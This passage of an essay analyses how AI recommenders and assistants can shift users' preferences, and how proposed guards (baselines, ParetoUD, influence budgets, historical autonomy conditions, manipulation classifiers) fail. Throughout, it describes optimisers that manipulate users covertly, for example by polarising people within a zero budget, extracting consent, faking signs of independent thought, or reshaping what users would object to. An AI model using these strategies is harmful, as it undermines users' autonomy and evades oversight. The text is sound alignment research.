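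Even this constraint has a gap, because it applies to each person's probabilities separately. Suppose a million undecided voters, if left alone, would each be equally likely to come to favour either of two parties. An app waits to see which party's supporters will be easier to please this year, with each party equally likely, and steers all the voters towards that party. Each voter still has a 50% chance of favouring each party, so the app obeys the constraint even though it makes them all favour the same one. A designer could close this gap by applying the constraint to everyone's preferences jointly, but would then have to predict how a million people would have influenced one another without the app.

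### Acting only when every self agrees

Both of these objectives give up on helping people to change for the better in ways they would not have managed alone. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose one that permits influence if every version of the person would welcome it. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when condition θ scores every step. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

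EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where a condition is reachable if some policy could bring it about. The ParetoUD objective chooses a policy from this set that is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy in the set is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one.

Each time the system shows Bob the theories, the original Bob loses 110 points compared with inaction. He therefore vetoes any policy that includes a showing, which leaves inaction as the only permitted policy. ParetoUD also leaves the tired woman on her couch, because her numbers are the same as Bob's.

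ParetoUD permits more influence when a person's possible selves disagree less. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future self would prefer its own career, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck would be worst. An assistant may therefore encourage either career. ParetoUD does not determine which, so an assistant that earned a commission from catering colleges could encourage cooking because of the commission.

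Unanimity can also be a poor guide to how well someone's life is going. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD allows this because all his possible selves would rather he drank two units than one. But once he is anxious, Charlie scores his days at −5, down from −1. Carroll and colleagues admit the example is far-fetched, but it shows that all of a person's possible selves can approve of a policy that leaves the person less satisfied.

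The table gives the best policy they find under each objective.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | The tired woman | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts | Do nothing | Push him into poetry | Do nothing | Make him anxious |
| No departure allowed | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Make him anxious |

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the ParetoUD test and that the test would often recommend it in practice. The problem probably gets worse as systems become more capable, because they could turn a person into more possible selves, each of which gets a veto. If an assistant could turn a pupil into someone who despised mathematics, that possible self's objections could prevent the assistant from teaching her any mathematics.

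### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would allow some departure from the baseline but limit its size. One of their constraints on AI systems, bounded influence, compares a policy π with a baseline policy π₀, which need not be inaction. For teaching, it could be what a human tutor would do. The gap between them at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where E[θₜ] is the person's average preference state under each policy and d is a measure of distance. The constraint has two parts:

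Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

B is the total budget, and δ_max is a cap on the gap at each step. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences shift, but the formula limits how far preferences can be from the baseline at any time. It therefore allows a sudden shift that stays within the cap and forbids a twenty-year change that eventually exceeds it.

The total includes the person's difference from the baseline at every step, so a lasting change keeps adding to it. A daily gap of 0.3 reaches a limit of 6 in twenty days. If a pupil came to love mathematics for life and would not have done so under the baseline policy, the total would eventually exceed any fixed limit.

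A more serious problem is that the formula averages preferences before comparing them. Suppose Mona's political views lie on a scale from −1 to 1, and under the baseline policy she would stay at 0. People with strong views use a news app more, so the app tosses a coin and pushes her to 1 on heads or −1 on tails. Her average position is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as under the baseline. The gap is zero at every step, so the app passes even if both B and δ_max are zero. If it treats all its users this way, it can split a town of moderates into two opposing extremes without using any of its budget.

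A more sophisticated distance would not help. Suppose θ instead records Mona's chance of voting for each party. She starts at (0.5, 0.5), and the app moves her to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The average is still (0.5, 0.5), so its distance from her starting point is zero. A designer would have to measure how far Mona moves in each outcome and then average those distances, which in the first version gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

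Repairing the average would not affect how the optimiser uses its budget. Suppose an assistant has a budget of 6 and can get a user to enjoy either cooking or late-night shopping. Either change would put her 0.3 from the baseline for twenty days and use up the whole budget. Cooking would raise the assistant's estimate of her well-being by 10 points, and shopping, which is easier to supply, would raise it by 40, so the assistant will choose shopping. The constraint limits how much the assistant can change her preferences but not which ones it changes, so it will favour the changes that most raise its estimate over those she might have wanted. A designer could make shopping use more of the budget, but that means judging which preferences are worse, which this approach was supposed to avoid.

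### Penalties in recommender systems

Another way to limit influence is to penalise it in the optimiser's objective. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trains a recommender to maximise the sum of three scores for each item a user chooses. The scores are based on the user's present preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had if the system had recommended items at random.

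They tested this on simulated users who tended to adopt whichever preferences were easiest to satisfy. The table shows average totals over ten steps for recommenders that planned ahead.

| Recommender | By present preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

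The penalised recommender lost about 30% of its engagement, and the items it led people to choose were ones that their earlier selves would also have liked. The improvement in the last two columns is unsurprising, since the training rewarded it. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a far-sighted recommender would gain by manipulating people, so we can't use it to estimate how often real ones do.

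A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. The penalty still worked when they used this model to train recommenders. But the model estimated the unpenalised recommender's three-part score at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36, while its estimate for the penalised recommender was nearly right. It ranked the two correctly but badly underestimated the harm done by the one that had shifted people's preferences most. An optimiser that searched for such errors could do a lot of harm before the model's estimates showed it.

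A large enough gain can also outweigh a penalty. With equal weights on the three scores, each step after Bob's conversion is worth 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, while doing nothing is worth 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, so the penalty protects him. But if the converted Bob valued the theories at more than 230, converting him would score higher than doing nothing over a long enough horizon.

### Choosing the baseline

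All these methods treat the baseline as acceptable, and it may not be. Suppose a man who gambles every week would soon gamble every day if left alone. A system that helped him stop would depart from the baseline, but one that went along with his worsening habit would not. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is not enough when that development involves addiction, discrimination or violence. A designer could choose a healthier baseline for the gambler, but that would mean judging his preferences after all.

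The result also depends on when the baseline begins. Suppose Bob is already a believer when the designers first meet him, but would recover after one step if left alone. If they calculate the baseline once, natural-shifts scoring has the system show him the theories at the first step, for 100 points, and then stop. If the system instead recalculates the baseline at every step from his present condition, it treats every step as the first and shows him the theories for ever. Designers might recalculate to keep the prediction up to date, but doing so counts each change the system has made as part of what would have happened anyway.

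A recommender system has to show people something, so doing nothing can't serve as the baseline. Researchers who study how social media amplifies content have compared recommenders with posts in reverse chronological order, random posts, rival recommenders and no platform at all. Each comparison gives a different measure of influence. Random recommendations are not neutral, since in the 2022 simulation they moved users' preferences in roughly the opposite direction from the engagement-maximising recommenders.

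The baseline becomes still harder to define when people already use AI every day. Suppose two companies offer equally addictive companion apps, and anyone who gave up one would switch to the other. Neither app makes its users more addicted than they would have been without it, so both stay within the limit, although together they have addicted all their users. The baseline could instead be the user's life without any AI, but nobody can observe how someone who grew up with AI would have turned out without it, and people who avoid AI by choice probably differ from everyone else in other ways.

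### What a cautious standard can still do

Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but argue that comparison with it still helps in analysing how AI systems behave. They think designers should be more careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. They take it as a reason to reconsider whether to build a system if ParetoUD permits only inaction.

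That is a reasonable response for a recommender that converts people to conspiracy theories. It is less convincing for a tutor or therapist, whom people seek out because they want to change. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the demands on a system should increase with its influence, so a weather app would need less scrutiny than a companion app someone talks to every night.

The baseline may be more useful for raising an alarm than in an optimiser's target. Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that large departures from the preference changes designers trust should lead to further investigation, and expected some to be harmless. A person could then look at what had changed and ask the users about it. If the optimiser were not rewarded for staying below the alarm's threshold, it would also have less incentive to find gaps like the one in Mona's average.

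A company could measure some of its influence by giving a new version of its assistant to a random half of its users and comparing how the two groups' preferences developed. The eight-week experiment on covert political persuasion used a similar design. Its comparison groups used an ordinary chatbot, so it could measure the added effect of the secret instructions on people's politics, but not the effect of talking to any chatbot for months.

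## Conditions on the history of a preference

A baseline comparison measures how much someone's preferences have changed, but two people's preferences can change equally in very different ways. One person may come to love cooking through a year of evening classes and another through a month of hypnosis. On a historical view, a person's preference should guide what others do for them only if it came about in the right way.

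Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, attributes an extreme version of this view to Kant, for whom autonomous preferences must arise directly from the will, with no outside cause. Upbringing shapes everyone's preferences, so nobody's preferences meet this condition. Later philosophers accept the influence of family and society, and try to say which influences deprive a preference of its authority.

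### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Sour-grapes preferences are ones that people lower to match what seems attainable. Elster objects to how these preferences form, because the fox's limited options change what he wants through a process he neither notices nor controls. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have.

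This separates the two ways of getting the student to stop minding rejection, which would get the same score from an optimiser. She is planning her character if she practises taking rejection lightly with a friend's help, but the change is a case of sour grapes if an adviser wears down her confidence until university seems out of reach.

The hardest cases for Elster are adjustments that nobody planned and few people would criticise. Suppose a runner loses the use of her legs and, over several years, comes to care more about music than sport. Her limited options caused the change without her noticing, but a helper who kept serving her ambitions as a runner would be treating her badly. Elster's condition also doesn't cover Bob's recommender, which changes what Bob wants without taking any option away.

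According to Franklin and colleagues, the philosopher Ben Colburn argues that subliminal influence interferes with people's autonomy because it hides the cause of the resulting preference, so they can't correctly understand why they have it. Franklin and colleagues infer from his account that manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and character planning are fine.

Taken literally, this would disqualify many innocent tastes, since few people know why they like the food they grew up with. Colburn's own condition is narrower and concerns only causes that work only if the person is unaware of how they are being influenced. A fondness for a grandmother's soup usually survives an explanation of where it came from. But the effects of a lot of manipulation also survive explanation, such as those of the guilt trips that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives as an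 example.

### Finding out how it happened

John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Their reflection must also be minimally rational and unimpaired. In later work, he asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how it came about.

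Pettigrew describes a case that is very hard for the later version, though he aims it at Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges. It is the happy parent case again, except that the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. When the parent later learns about these methods, they are glad the government used them, because otherwise they wouldn't have this child.

One could instead ask the parent whether the government should do the same to a stranger, since love for one's own child is no reason to say yes to that. Christman's original version also handles the case, because this person would have resisted if they had noticed what was happening. But it excludes too much. Suppose a boy hates reading, and his father leaves comics around the house with a little more text in them each month, until the boy is a keen reader. Christman's version would exclude the boy's new love of reading,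 because he too would have resisted if he had noticed.

Pettigrew thinks preference change creates a difficulty for any account of autonomy that relies on endorsement. If people need only endorse their preferences while they have them, a contented addict counts as autonomous. If they must have endorsed them earlier, many people changed by parenthood or illness don't count.

It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to each of a person's successive selves or to the whole person. Suppose a gambler tells a casino not to let him play beyond a certain limit. On the first view he has reduced the autonomy of the later self who wants to keep playing, while on the second he has exercised his own autonomy. Pettigrew raises these problems without claiming to solve them.

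### The philosopher and her copy

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two philosophers. Ann is exceptionally hard-working and developed her values over many years of reflection. Beth is equally talented but also cares about things besides philosophy. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase her competing values and give her values like Ann's. When Beth reflects on her new devotion to philosophy, she endorses it wholeheartedly, as Ann does.

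Mele concludes that Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's is not. Roughly, he holds that a value isn't a person's own if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for controlling their mental life, they can't now get rid of it, and they didn't arrange the bypassing themselves. On this view, Beth's sincere endorsement of her devotion isn't enough to make it autonomous.

The hardest case for this condition may be one from Mele's later work on free will. A goddess who can predict everything creates a particular embryo because she knows it will grow into a man who, thirty years later, will do something she wants done. He deliberates and revises his values like anyone else, so nothing bypasses his capacities. Mele uses the story to raise a question about determinism, but an optimiser could use a similar strategy with far less foresight than the goddess. It could choose which books,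 arguments and people someone encounters, and let that person do the reasoning.

### Working towards a value

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a kind of change that people bring about themselves, in which an aspirant works to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. For example, a student in a music appreciation class may find symphonies dull but listen carefully because she suspects they have a value she can't yet recognize. She doesn't need to know in advance what loving music is like, so the difficulty Paul raised about transformative choices doesn't stop her. The pupil who came to love mathematics may have been an aspirant too.

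But a cult recruit can also fit Callard's description of aspiration. He senses that the members understand something he doesn't, studies their books for years, and reproaches himself whenever his doubts return. Much of the change the cult wants comes from his own effort. Some good changes also involve no aspiration, as when a bigot becomes less prejudiced because he happens to like his new neighbours. Callard describes one way people take part in becoming who they are, and she doesn't offer it as a test for manipulation.

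### Two stories with the same numbers

None of these conditions is satisfactory, but there is a strong argument that a guard needs some condition on history. Ann and Beth have the same values and the same attitudes to those values, so no test of their present preferences or meta-preferences can distinguish them. Examining how their preferences changed may not be enough either, since Carroll and colleagues show that even a complete mathematical description of the change can leave out what matters.

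They compare Bob with Diana, a tired woman whom an app can nudge off the couch. While she is tired, she doesn't want the app to nudge her. Once she is energised, she does, and if the app stops, she gets tired again. Her states, rewards and transitions are identical to Bob's.

Any rule that uses only this structure must therefore treat the two alike, either converting Bob and getting Diana moving or leaving both alone. If it is right to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, every such rule is wrong about one of them. Coherence over time, later approval, averages over selves and distance from a baseline can all be calculated from these numbers, so none of them can distinguish the two cases.

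Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging Diana might be paternalistic, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace. One pair of stories that share a structure but deserve different treatment is enough for the argument. If Diana bought the app last week to get herself off the couch, most people would probably accept that her story and Bob's are such a pair.

Adding a record of the past to the model isn't enough. Carroll and colleagues prove that any way of scoring whole histories can be rewritten as an ordinary decision process in which each state includes everything that has happened so far and the agent receives the whole score at the end. So the mathematics can express a historical condition. But for both Bob and Diana, the record would be that the system influenced them at every step. It would leave out what the influence consisted of.

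### Would a richer model tell them apart?

An obvious reply is that the model is too simple. A designer could add variables for the person's beliefs, the evidence the system showed them and whether they agreed to the change. Given some plausible details, Bob and Diana would then look quite different.

| | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs after the influence | Lower | Unchanged |
| What the system shows | Material chosen to convince him | Reminders to exercise |
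| Consent | None | She bought the app for this purpose |

This reply succeeds for Bob and Diana. Carroll and colleagues have not shown that every richer model contains another such pair, and they accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description. They answer mainly on practical grounds, doubting that designers could identify everything relevant and get people to report it. A designer can label a few cases by hand, but a social media system may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

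The new variables also require judgements. Carroll and colleagues mention scoring outcomes by what a person would think of them if their beliefs were correct. Somebody has to decide which beliefs are correct, which is easy for most conspiracy theories and much harder for religions. Consent is no easier to judge, since Bob might have ticked a box asking for "content that challenges you", and it is unclear whether that counts as consent to a change in his preferences.

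Once consent counts towards the target, the optimiser can raise its score by obtaining it. Under real-time scoring over ten steps, converting Bob scores 700 points more than leaving him alone. If the designer allows conversion only with a recorded agreement, the optimiser gains by getting Bob to tick the box whenever doing so loses it fewer than 700 points. So the richer model can describe the difference between Bob and Diana, but a target that uses it may still be exploitable.

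### Applying historical conditions to AI

Nora Ammann's series of essays *The Value Change Problem* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In one example, two people come to love jazz, but only one does so legitimately. Both end up with the same taste, so the difference must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann's preliminary criterion is how far the person determined the change themselves, and it matters whether they could have changed course along the way.

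This sensibly improves on asking only whether the person is pleased. The ability to change course would also help distinguish evening classes from a cult that punishes people who leave. But self-determination comes in degrees, and the cult recruit who studied for years has a lot of it by some measures.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, pay more attention to the system doing the influencing. They identify four possible marks of manipulation, each of which is hard to measure:

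- A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. But a system can have an incentive without acting on it, and one that learned from manipulative human writing may manipulate people without gaining any reward.
- It has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Researchers disagree about when this is true of a machine.
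- Its influence is covert to the degree that the person is unaware of it. Asking people whether a system influenced them can itself prompt them to say yes.
- It does harm if the person would have been better off without its action, which requires a baseline.

Intent looks particularly useful in a case like Clara's, where the assistant and the friend could show her the same four reports but would have acted differently if the pile had been different. An investigator can test this by changing the pile. The investigator doesn't have to ask Clara anything, but does need to be able to run the experiment on the assistant. Carroll and colleagues discuss a related test of whether a system changes its behaviour in ways that preserve its influence.

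### A million and a half conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to look for such changes in ordinary use. They sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. A small model discarded those with little bearing on the question, which left 110,233. A larger model rated these for signs that the user might be losing control of their beliefs, values or actions. In a check on 50 conversations, its severity ratings on a four-level scale matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

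The researchers wanted to know whether users' value judgements were authentic, but a transcript rarely shows what someone authentically values. So they mostly measured the potential for distortion. A user who keeps asking who is right in a quarrel and accepts every verdict is at risk, even if the verdicts happen to match the user's own values. The researchers also looked for explicit signs that distortion had occurred.

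| Type of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions that don't fit the user's values | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

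Sharma and colleagues found no distorted value judgements partly because of how they separated distorted values from developed ones. A value counted as distorted only if the user adopted it from the chatbot and then expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the chatbot's influence. Signs of legitimate development included arguing back, feeling clarity or relief, and saying "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me". The researchers ran the classifier on one conversation at a time, so it would miss anyone who had second thoughts later and didn't return to say so. They also had no confirmed example to test this part of the classifier on.

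By this criterion, the converted Bob's values would not count as distorted, because he has no regrets. The more completely a system changes someone, the less likely the test is to detect it. Sharma and colleagues recognise that this kind of distortion can happen without the person knowing, and warn against reading the zero as evidence that it never happens.

Their results for beliefs show how much the criterion matters. There they tested whether the user had come to believe something false, which doesn't depend on the user's approval. They found hundreds of cases, including people who adopted conspiracy theories and ended relationships because of them. Most of these users still expressed the belief and expressed no regret, so a test based on regret would have missed them.

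Users' ratings were also a poor warning. In a separate collection of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations containing actions that users regretted were rated well below average.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer and supplies the reward when developers train a chatbot. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. This barely changed how often the chosen answer did so. That is somewhat reassuring about this reward model, but it also means that training a chatbot to score well on it would not remove the problem.

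### Keeping to the letter of the condition

The signs that a preference developed legitimately are plausible evidence when nobody is trying to produce them. An assistant scored on these signs could invite objections it knew how to answer, praise the user for thinking independently, and ask them to put the conclusion in their own words. The user would have argued back, felt relieved and said "I've decided", even though the assistant had chosen the conclusion before the conversation began.

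The philosophers' conditions have similar loopholes. An optimiser can avoid creating sour grapes by leaving every option available and making one more attractive. It can avoid bypassing people's reasoning by supplying the arguments and letting them reason. It can also turn them into aspirants by giving them something to work towards.

An optimiser can also change what people would reject. This weakens Christman's condition, which seems better protected because it depends on whether the person would reject the process on learning of it. Suppose an assistant spends a year recommending stories about people who were grateful that a friend had secretly steered them, and the user gradually comes to think that good friends do this. If someone then shows her how the assistant changed her politics, she may approve and say it should do the same for strangers. Asking her about the year of stories wouldn't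 help, because she would judge them by the standards they gave her.

A designer could instead show the record to people who had never used the assistant. Historical conditions have an advantage here, because nothing the optimiser does today can alter what it did last year. The judges would need a record that the assistant hadn't written or edited, and their objections might not be the user's own. They might also find nothing wrong, because each story could be harmless and worth recommending by itself. To discover that the assistant was steering the user, they would need to know what it would have recommended if she had started with the opposite views. The record doesn't contain that, so someone would have to run the assistant again with different users and compare the results.
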